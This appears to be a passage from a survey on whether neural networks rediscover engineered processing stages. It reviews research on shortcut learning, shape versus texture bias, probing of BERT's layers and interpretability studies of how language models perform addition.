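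#### One pixel

A tiny cue can also displace all the others. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training picture. For each class, they searched the 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours for the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pictures. Every frog, for example, had the same odd colour at the same point. They left the test pictures unaltered.

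A ResNet-18 scored 15.6% on the test after training on the altered pictures, compared with 94.0% after training on normal ones. Guessing would give 10%. A DenseNet fell from 94.1% to 11.5%, and a small vision transformer from 87.5% to 18.2%. When the altered pixels were moved onto pictures of other classes, the ResNet-18 predicted the class that matched the pixel 72% of the time.

The networks predictably used the pixel, since it always identified the class, but they also learned very little about the rest of the picture. Wu and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values when training accuracy first reached 90%. The weights had moved much less than in training on normal pictures, as we would expect if using the pixel was the solution nearest to the starting weights.

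One observation by Wu and colleagues doesn't fit the simple account. A ResNet-18 that had already learned from normal pictures still came to rely on the pixel when they trained it further on altered ones. Such a network classifies 99.5% of the altered training pictures correctly from the start, so its loss should be too low to cause much change. The weight decay they used in training may explain the change, because it favours solutions with smaller weights even when the loss is already low.

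### Changing what the network learns first

If availability and predictivity decide a network's strategy, researchers should be able to change that strategy by changing the training pictures. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first tested whether shape is inherently harder for convolutional networks to learn than texture. They used pictures of a large letter made of many small copies of another letter, and AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. They concluded that the networks' preference for texture comes from training on ImageNet.

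Part of it comes from how engineers prepare the pictures. Standard training shows the network a random crop, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often cuts through the object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface, and this makes shape a less reliable cue. Using the centre of each picture instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias in the cue-conflict test from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. The team then kept random crops and added other changes one after another:

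| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Hybrids named by shape | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 71.1% |

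The share of hybrids named by shape more than tripled, so shape bias didn't rise only because the network got worse at recognizing textures. The last three rows also show that texture helps on ImageNet itself, and a network that stops using it loses accuracy.

The infant-like training of Lu and colleagues delays the learning of fine texture, which can't lower the loss while the pictures are still blurred and faint. On ecoset, a set of 1.5 million pictures, ordinary training gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Besides the version with a shape bias of 90%, the team trained one that reached 70% with an accuracy of 65.0%, and another that reached 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy.

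Blur contributed less than earlier research had assumed. In a smaller experiment, imitating only the development of sharpness gave a shape bias of 41%, while imitating only the development of sensitivity to contrast gave 73%. When the team applied the same levels of degradation in random order, the network chose by shape less often, especially later in training. This supports the idea that a cue learned early keeps an advantage after others become available.

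The best strategy also depends on what the network must classify. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard network with a version designed to favour shape, after retraining only the last layer of each. The shape-favouring network did better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but far worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%), which often differ mainly in their coats. The two did equally well on a dataset consisting only of textures, so a preference for shape can't fully explain the lower accuracy on dogs.

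The strategy a network learns depends on its design as well as its data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of digits and photographs much like those of Shah and colleagues. Changing only the activation function, the rule by which each unit converts its input into its output, shifted the networks' reliance from the simple half of the collage to the other half. But with enough training, they came to rely mainly on the simple half again.

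### More data, larger networks and pretraining

Most of these networks are small and learned from limited data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for what happens as the data grow. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A strategy p then has the total cost

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the strategy, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost.

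Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while a more complex strategy takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The complex strategy takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per example, so the shortcut compresses the data better up to 4,500 examples, and the complex strategy does beyond that.

The team tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into those below and above five. Each digit also had a colour that partly predicted the answer and a small watermark that predicted it well, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. They estimated L for each cue from how quickly a network learned it when no other cue was informative. Across configurations, the predicted amount of data at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed amount.

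With more data, the networks switched from using colour to using the shape of the digit. Still more data could lead them to use the watermark, which is useless in new surroundings, so a larger dataset can remove one shortcut and make another worth learning. The theory also suggests why pretraining might help, since a network that has already learned about shapes needs fewer additional bits to use them. The experiments did not test this, because every network was trained from scratch.

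The theory assumes that training finds the most economical strategy, but it doesn't always. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and simpler fully connected networks on parity tasks, in which the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an even or odd number of ones. More bits make the rule harder to find. With 18 bits and 10,000 training steps, a transformer scored 76% on new inputs after training on 8,000 examples but only 50%, which is chance, after training on 80,000. With ten times as many steps, the larger dataset gave 100%, so it had contained enough information to learn the rule.

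Paren also combined five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, with one difficult cue that was always right. Given 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, yet in most settings they failed to use the reliable cue once it involved ten or more bits. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the fully connected networks, while the transformers often did worse. The models were tiny and were tested on an unusually hard kind of rule, but the results show that more data and computation don't automatically overcome a bias toward easy cues.

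The evidence on model size is mixed. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained models on one kind of data and then on others. Small models that began with unsuitable data remained worse at what they learned later, whereas the order made almost no difference in sufficiently large models. If the same holds for cues, the cue a network learns first should have a less lasting advantage in larger networks, and a schedule like that of Lu and colleagues might have less effect on a very large one. But *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that larger time series forecasting models were more strongly biased toward simple continuations than smaller ones.

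The broadly trained vision models in earlier sections, such as CLIP and DINOv2, used shape and the arrangement of parts better than most networks trained on ImageNet labels. They differ from those networks in data and training task as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the role of simplicity bias in large modern models as underexplored. Broad data probably help by making shortcuts fail more often, but there is no good evidence that size alone weakens the preference for easy cues.

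### When a stage should appear

These results suggest that a network should rediscover an engineer's stage when that stage is the simplest way to reach a low loss, which depends largely on the data. BERT's results on HANS fit this, since BERT learned to distinguish who did what to whom only after McCoy and colleagues added training pairs that required it. The breadth of the task should matter too, because the formula of Marty and colleagues counts the description of an outline detector once but counts its benefit on every example where the outline helps. A network that must name, locate and count objects should therefore be more likely to compute outlines than one that only tells cars from trucks.

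This prediction can be tested only if we measure which stage is "cheapest" separately from which stage the network learns. If we gave that label to whatever stage a network learned, no result could count against the prediction. Marty and colleagues made a separate measurement by timing how quickly a network learned each cue alone.

An intermediate stage might be part of the simplest solution and still not appear, because gradient descent improves a network in small steps and each step has to lower the loss. Detecting an object's outline, for example, helps only if later layers can use the outline, and training doesn't teach them to use it before earlier layers produce it. Parity is an extreme case, since finding some of the relevant bits lowers the loss no more than finding none. Engineers avoid the problem by giving each stage its own target.

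The prediction could also fail in the other direction, if a network computed a stage that its task didn't reward. The stage might remain from pretraining on other tasks, or arise as a by-product of something else the network needs.

A fair test would first measure how many examples a network needs to learn the task when only the stage can solve it, and how many when only the shortcut can. From these numbers, the formula predicts how much mixed data should make a network switch to the stage. Researchers could then train networks on either side of that point and change the encoded stage inside them to see whether the output changes accordingly. The account would be wrong for that task if networks well past the predicted point still did not use the stage, or if networks well short of it already did. Marty and colleagues did the first part of this test, but for cues in the input rather than stages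 inside the network.

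## If a network bypasses a stage, is the stage missing or only unused?

A network that reaches its answers by a shortcut may still compute the stage an engineer would have built, and the only way to find out is to examine its activations. Tenney and colleagues did this with BERT, a language network that answered incorrectly on HANS examples designed to catch reliance on word overlap. Theirs is the best-known study of this kind, and also the best-known evidence that networks rediscover the engineered pipeline.

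### How the stages were located in BERT

The team kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes for eight kinds of linguistic analysis. Each probe received the activations for one or two stretches of a sentence and had to label those stretches. For instance, given "paid" and "the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", a probe for semantic roles should label the actor as the one who pays.

The version of BERT they used has 24 layers, and they assigned each analysis a position among them in two ways. One lets the probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learn the weights, s_ℓ, for itself. The *centre of gravity*, Σ ℓ · s_ℓ, is then the average layer number by those weights. The other method trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in the probe's score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

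expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ.

Suppose the score rises by 6 points at layer 1, 3 points at layer 2 and 1 point at layer 10. The expected layer is (6 + 6 + 10)/10, or 2.2.

By this measure, the analyses came in roughly the order of a textbook pipeline. Word classes came first, between layers 3 and 4, followed by phrases, grammatical relations and semantic roles. Coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) came between layers 9 and 10.

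These are averages over many sentences, and Tenney and his colleagues point out that individual sentences can depart from the order. In a baseball report about a player who "smoked toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. Deeper in the network, they identified it as the thing being smoked, and only then relabelled it as an organisation, the team. In another sentence, the probes first labelled "today" in "china today" as a date, then labelled the whole phrase as the name of a broadcaster.

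Revisions like these are evidence against a strict pipeline, in which later stages can't correct earlier ones. But engineers didn't always build strict pipelines. The cheque reader passed on several possible segmentations for later stages to choose between, and Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) note in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that the pioneers of machine translation also tried to preserve ambiguity for later stages.

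### Is the order real?

Niu and co-workers doubt that an expected layer shows where an analysis happens. For all eight analyses, the largest improvement came within the first four layers, and for six of them it came at the first. A high expected layer therefore reflects many small improvements in higher layers. In an extreme case, improvements of 6 points at layer 1 and 4 points at layer 21 would give an expected layer of 9, even though layer 9 brought no improvement.

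The two measures also give different results. The expected layer correlates strongly with the pipeline order (0.93), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (0.32, which could easily be chance with eight analyses). Niu and colleagues call the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive". They think the data are equally consistent with surface, grammatical and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread most evenly.

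Niu and his co-workers also used their own probe to test a smaller BERT on ten other properties. The probe drew on lower layers for surface properties, such as sentence length, than for the rest, but the layers it used for grammatical and semantic properties were hardly distinguishable. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "semantic" group included tense and whether the subject is singular, which they agree are arguably matters of grammar.

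The choice of test sentences can change the order too. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) measures how much of a sentence each prediction spans. Relating two distant words tends to take more layers than relating two neighbours. At every length the team examined, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than name recognition. Yet the order reverses if the test sentences contain only long relations and short names. The team could produce 196 different rankings by varying the mix of lengths separately for each of seven analyses.

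Seven analyses can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so the data still exclude most orders, and many of the 196 that remain require an unnatural mix of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues also reproduced the original results. They object to the explanation, since an analysis may appear late only because its examples are long.

The order is not peculiar to English, since *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found roughly the same progression in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. But within word classes, supposedly a single early stage, different classes behaved differently. Probes got better at recognising closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, up to about the sixth layer, and then their accuracy levelled off. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer than accuracy on nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify towards the end,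 and the probes confused nouns with adjectives more often in the second half of the network than in the first. These patterns come from the 15% of words that at least one probe got wrong, since every probe got the rest right.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models, including some larger and newer than BERT, up to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. It tested for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). Linear probes read the dictionary form best in the first few layers, where a model has done little computation. They read inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer in most of the languages. These patterns held across model families, but neither property appears at a particular depth as the output of a stage would. The study gives little evidence about whether larger models follow the order found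 in BERT, because neither property is a parse.

BERT seems to encode much of what the textbook stages would produce, with simple surface properties readable in earlier layers than more complex ones. The evidence for a sequence of separate stages is much weaker. A probe also cannot show that BERT uses the information the probe reads, as Tenney and his co-workers acknowledged.

### Information that the task never needed

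A network can encode a property that didn't help with its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained a network only on MultiNLI pairs in which the main verb of both sentences is in the past tense, so tense couldn't help it decide between entailment, contradiction and neutral. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both networks for tense, using new sentences in the past and the present.

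In one of their networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense pairs alone and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular.

Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been learned from other text and already reflected differences like the one between "walk" and "walked". With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

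A network can retain information that is irrelevant to its task, especially when it has spare capacity. Ravichander and colleagues gave a network an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. Probes could still detect which strings contained a c well above chance, though less accurately when the network had fewer units.

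A network can encode the stages, which is the weakest form of rediscovery, even if its task gave it no reason to compute them. The networks in these experiments were older and simpler than BERT, but this point doesn't depend on their design.

### Removing a property to see what breaks

To test whether a network uses a property, an experimenter has to change its activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well the model still predicted words.

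BERT's activations for a word are 768 numbers, which we can picture as a point in 768-dimensional space. To delete word class, the team trained a linear probe to predict it from these points, then flattened the space along the directions the probe used, which made that probe useless. They repeated this on the flattened points, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

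Flattening the space damages the activations no matter which property it targets, so the team also removed the same number of directions at random as a control. If deleting the property hurts BERT's performance much more than the random removal does, BERT was probably using the property or something closely tied to it.

The table gives results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted is hidden, as in training. With its activations intact, BERT predicts about 57% of the hidden words correctly.

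| Property | Accuracy of a probe for it | Word prediction after deleting it | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word class (12 classes) | 84% | 33% | 55% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 91% | 48% | 57% |
| Start of a phrase | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 56% | 57% |
| Grammatical relation | 71% | 5% | 5% |

BERT evidently uses word class. Without that information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In sentences the team inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". The smaller drop for nouns makes sense, because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

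Phrase boundaries are the opposite case. A probe finds them about as accurately as it finds word classes, but deleting the information about them lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about a point at most. When the word being predicted was visible, the deletion improved accuracy very slightly.

The result for grammatical relations is less informative than Elazar and colleagues suggest. They conclude that BERT needs this information, but deleting it removed so many directions that removing as many at random did exactly as much damage. With the word visible, the two results also differed little, at 7% and 12%.

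#### Used earlier, or recovered later

BERT may already have used phrase boundaries by the last layer and no longer need them there. When the team deleted properties from earlier layers instead, removing the ends of phrases did the most harm at layer 6 of 12, and removing their starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7. A stage that BERT uses halfway through would therefore look unused in a test of only the last layer.

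The same experiment complicates the order Tenney and his co-workers found. With the words visible, deleting word class did most harm at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points, although word class is supposed to be the earliest stage. Elazar and colleagues regard this as partly disagreeing with the pipeline account. But the two studies measure different things, and BERT could identify word classes in its early layers and still depend on them near the end, just as the cheque reader's grammar depends on the recogniser's labels.

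A deletion may also do little harm because later layers restore the deleted information. When the team deleted word class from any of the first seven layers, again with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT can rebuild a property from information the probes missed. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a property is unused, unless the experimenter also checks that it stays deleted.

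A large effect is also ambiguous, because the deleted directions may carry something else that merely correlates with the property. To test this, the team gave the correct word classes back to BERT as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully, so losing word class is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

### Shape that classifiers encode but don't follow

A network can encode information without using it, so failing to use a stage doesn't prove that the stage is absent. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, checked whether networks trained on ImageNet, which prefer texture in cue-conflict tests, still encode shape. They estimated how many units track each cue by comparing activations for pairs of pictures that shared a shape but not a texture, or a texture but not a shape. More units tracked texture, but a substantial number tracked shape,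 mostly in the last few layers. The networks acquired most of this shape information within the first few passes through the training data.

They also trained small read-out networks on the frozen activations. These could separate an object from its background fairly well, but were much worse at identifying which kind of object each pixel belonged to. This is the most relevant finding for the engineer's outline stage, because it suggests that a network that prefers texture when cues conflict can still contain enough information to draw a rough silhouette. The read-out may compute some of the silhouette itself, but in the later experiment with 25 vision transformers, the distinction between object and background was far easier to read out from trained networks than from ones with random weights.

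Networks do not preserve everything, however. In *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial images, controlling how well shape, texture and colour each predicted the label. When two cues predicted it equally well, the networks mainly encoded one of them, usually the one that a linear probe could read more easily before training. Training strengthened the cues the task needed and partly suppressed the others. Sometimes an easy cue suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

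A bypassed stage can therefore be partly present. Training can weaken it without removing it, and how much of it a probe recovers will depend on the layer, the task and the competing cues.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network encodes a neglected cue, we should be able to make it follow that cue without teaching it anything new. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

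The usual measure for such data is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network handles worst. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of about 75%. Kirichenko and her co-workers then froze every layer except the last, which computes the answer as a weighted sum of the activations below it. They retrained those final weights on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each combination, and worst-group accuracy rose to about 93%.

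The retrained classifier got all its information about birds from activations the original network already produced. The original network had therefore encoded enough about the birds to do much better, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

Before the retraining, the network was already using the bird alongside the background shortcut. A network that relied only on the background would get nearly every waterbird on land wrong, but at 75% accuracy, this one followed the bird in most of the pictures where the two cues conflicted. The ResNet-50 had also been trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird, so the neglected information may have come from that earlier training, much as tense came from the word vectors in the experiments of Ravichander and colleagues.

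The method helped less with language inference. On MultiNLI, where negation in the hypothesis is a shortcut for predicting "contradiction", it raised worst-group accuracy from about 66% to 75%. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the network lacked the information it needed, or had it in a form that a weighted sum can't use.

The same method helps to settle whether full retraining on Stylized-ImageNet, which raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, built new shape features or gave existing ones more influence. When Kirichenko and her co-workers retrained only the last layer on stylised pictures, shape bias rose from about a fifth to only about a third. The standard network therefore already had some usable shape information that its last layer underused, but most of the change from full retraining must have come from the earlier layers.

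Last-layer retraining is in effect a probe for the label, so it can show that the frozen activations contain enough information to recognise a waterbird, but not whether the network recognises it by its outline, beak or plumage.

### Swapping a stage's value in newer models

Deleting a property from inside a network shows whether the network needs it. Replacing the property's value with another is more informative, because if the network works like a pipeline, we can predict exactly how its answer should change. If an engineered system first found the subject of a sentence and then chose the verb to match, changing the system's internal record of the subject from singular to plural would change "walks" to "walk".

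Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied this idea to grammar in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. In "the book that the editor read", the phrase "the book" is understood as the object of "read", although it comes earlier in the sentence. Questions such as "What did the editor read?" have a similar structure, and an engineer's parser would treat them alike. The team ran language models on pairs of sentences and copied selected parts of the activations from one run into the other. If a part encodes the fact that an earlier phrase has not yet been matched to its grammatical role, copying it should change the model's next-word predictions. They found that the models had learned similar analyses for several of these constructions. The models therefore use something like this part of a parse, though the results also depended on details such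 as how frequent a construction is.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that a model used both a stage and a shortcut to produce the same answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An engineer's system would first look up the state and then its capital. The team broke the model's activations down into features with recognisable meanings, and found that features for Texas were active as the model worked out the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. But they also traced a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the state. The evidence for this connection is less direct, because it comes from a simplified copy of the model rather than from replacing features.

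A stage that a model uses in one task may have little influence in another. For example, amplifying the syntax-processing components of a small Gemma 3 hardly improved its near-chance score on HANS. These components affect the model's handling of grammar elsewhere, so the low score doesn't mean the model has no syntax. But they may not supply the particular analysis HANS requires. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews growing evidence that language models learn hierarchical syntax, and argues that causal interventions, combined with careful control over training, can help settle what they have learned.

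Each of these interventions covers a single construction or prompt, in models well behind the leading ones of 2026. They show that current methods can detect a stage in use, but there are too few of them to estimate how often large models use the stages an engineer would build.

### A procedure for telling the outcomes apart

If a classifier fails a cue-conflict test, the experiments above suggest the following steps for finding out whether its outline stage is missing or only unused.

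1. **Look for the stage at every layer.** Train probes of several strengths to recover the outline, and compare them with the same probes on the raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the network. If no probe does better on the trained network, the stage is probably absent. This conclusion remains provisional, because a different probe might find it.
2. **Change the stage where a probe finds it.** Replace the encoded outline of a cat with that of an elephant, leaving the rest of the activations as they were, and check with a new probe that later layers haven't restored the cat. As a control, make random changes of the same size. If the answers on ordinary pictures stay the same whichever layer we change, the network encodes the outline but doesn't use it for this task.
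3. **Change the shortcut in the same way.** If changing the outline does affect the answers, replace the encoded texture as well. When each change moves some answers towards the animal we swapped in, the network uses the outline alongside the shortcut. Recording which pictures respond to which change shows how the network divides the work between them.

Probes alone can't complete the second step, because activations that a probe reads poorly can still control the answer, as in Huang and Chang's counting network. So even if the first step finds only a faint trace of the outline, it is worth changing that trace to see whether the answer changes before calling the stage absent.

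## When a network's arithmetic is traced in full, does it follow the school method?

We know exactly what each stage of arithmetic should produce, whereas it is hard to say in advance what an outline stage would look like inside a network. To add 36 and 59 by the school method, we add the last digits to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. If a network works this way, it must hold a value for the carry somewhere, and changing that value from 1 to 0 should change its answer from 95 to 85.

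### Finding the parts that do the sum

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four general language models do arithmetic: two versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). None had extra training in arithmetic. The team gave them bare problems in the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", and studied the problems they answered correctly.

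The main technique was activation patching. The team ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the activations of one component with the saved ones. If the component matters, the right answer, 158, should become less probable, and 38, the answer to the other problem, more probable. With P for probabilities before the swap, P\* for those after it, r for the right answer and r′ for the other one, the component's effect is

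E = ½ · [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)].

Suppose a swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The effect is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. A component with no influence scores 0.

In the smaller Llama, most of the important components were blocks of neurons, which transform the information at one position in the text. Very few attention heads, which copy information between positions, had much effect. Three of them brought the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign. From the middle of the network on, a probe at that position could read out the answer. When the team replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by its score for the right answer. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

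### What the neurons respond to

Most of the important neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. They sorted these into five types:

- *range*: one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180;
- *remainder*: a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, as when the first number is even;
- *digit pattern*: certain digits stand in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units;
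- *equal numbers*: the two numbers are the same, in which case some neurons for subtraction support the answer 0;
- *several results*: in division only, the result is one of a few unrelated numbers.

Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. For 226 − 68, one active neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180. Suppose a second does the same for results from 130 to 160, a third for results ending in 8, and each adds one point. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. The real model combines many more neurons in the same way, with unequal weights. The school method would have to borrow from the tens, because 8 is larger than 6, but nothing in this process corresponds to borrowing.

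The team classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics. The criterion was fairly loose, because a neuron qualified if its strongest responses overlapped by 60% with the problems that fit a pattern, and the team tested each neuron against a great many ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

The knock-out tests are better evidence. Silencing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems that fit its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. Silencing neurons whose patterns fit a particular problem also reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of other neurons. In Pythia, silencing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

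These tests show that the neurons matter for the problems they seem to be about, but not that they act as separate rules, because the parts of a single coordinated method could pass the same tests. The model's errors don't settle this either. The team expected problems with wrong answers to have fewer matching neurons, but on average they had more. On those problems, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

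The models' input also made the school method difficult, because all four read a number such as 226 as a single symbol rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. A later paper, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, which is closer to the school method's columns. But its main experiments avoided problems that require carrying, so they are better evidence for the columns than for carrying.

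### Two paths to 95

Researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the method they had used for the capital of Texas. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. The first path puts the sum near 92. The second includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which supports answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

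The school method uses the carry to decide between 85 and 95, while the model uses its estimate, which only has to fall between 90 and 100. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model's answer would be off by ten.

The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. The exact digits are therefore weak evidence. The evidence that the paths are separate is stronger, because suppressing the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers did not affect the last-digit path.

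Like the first step of the school method, the last-digit path adds 6 and 9 and keeps the 5. The model uses one of the engineer's stages and replaces the next with an estimate. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model worked out the year of a journal citation or a value in a spreadsheet, so the model hasn't merely memorised this sum.

When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Its description is therefore not evidence that it has rediscovered the school method. The tracing captures only a fraction of the computation and may include artefacts of the tools. It also covers only answers given immediately. A model that writes out the columns before answering may well follow the school method on the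 page.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

In all three, the activations for a number a lie close to a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. Its coordinates are a itself and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. We can picture each pair as the hand of a dial with T marks. On the dial with ten marks, 36 points to 6. To add two numbers, the model would turn each hand by the amount for the second number:

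| Marks on the dial | Hand for 36 | Hand for 59 | After adding the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Among the possible sums, only 95 and 195 fit all four dials, and the straight line rules out 195. No dial passes a carry to another, because a hand that goes past the top starts again. The 100-mark dial would nearly be enough by itself, but its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart. Those on the 10-mark dial are 36 degrees apart, so it can correct a small error in the last digit.

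To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran them on a different sum, *a′* + *b*, and replaced the activations for *a′*. In GPT-J, the score of the answer to *a* + *b* rose by 8.34 when they put in the real activations for *a*, by 7.21 when they put in only the helix's approximation of them, and by 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms instead. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

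They also found a sequence of steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. This looks like a pipeline, but not the school method. They couldn't isolate the rotation, so they infer it from its inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods.

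### Do the accounts conflict?

For single neurons, the heuristics and the helix often describe the same thing. The wave cos(2π(n − 8)/10) is 1 when n ends in 8 and 0.81 when n ends in 7 or 9. A neuron that responds when this wave is above 0.9 therefore responds to numbers ending in 8, which is one of Nikankin's digit patterns. Similarly, a wave with a period of 100 can pick out a range, such as 150 to 180. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of such waves, the model kept about 75% of its original performance.

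The two paths that Anthropic's researchers found also fit this picture. The small dials give the last digit, and the large one gives the approximate size. But the researchers also found important features that waves don't describe, such as one for sums that begin with 9.

The main disagreement is whether the pieces form a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, later reported that Llama 3.1 uses the same addition module for "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?". This favours a shared procedure, at least in that model, because rules about particular ranges of numbers wouldn't obviously help with days of the week.

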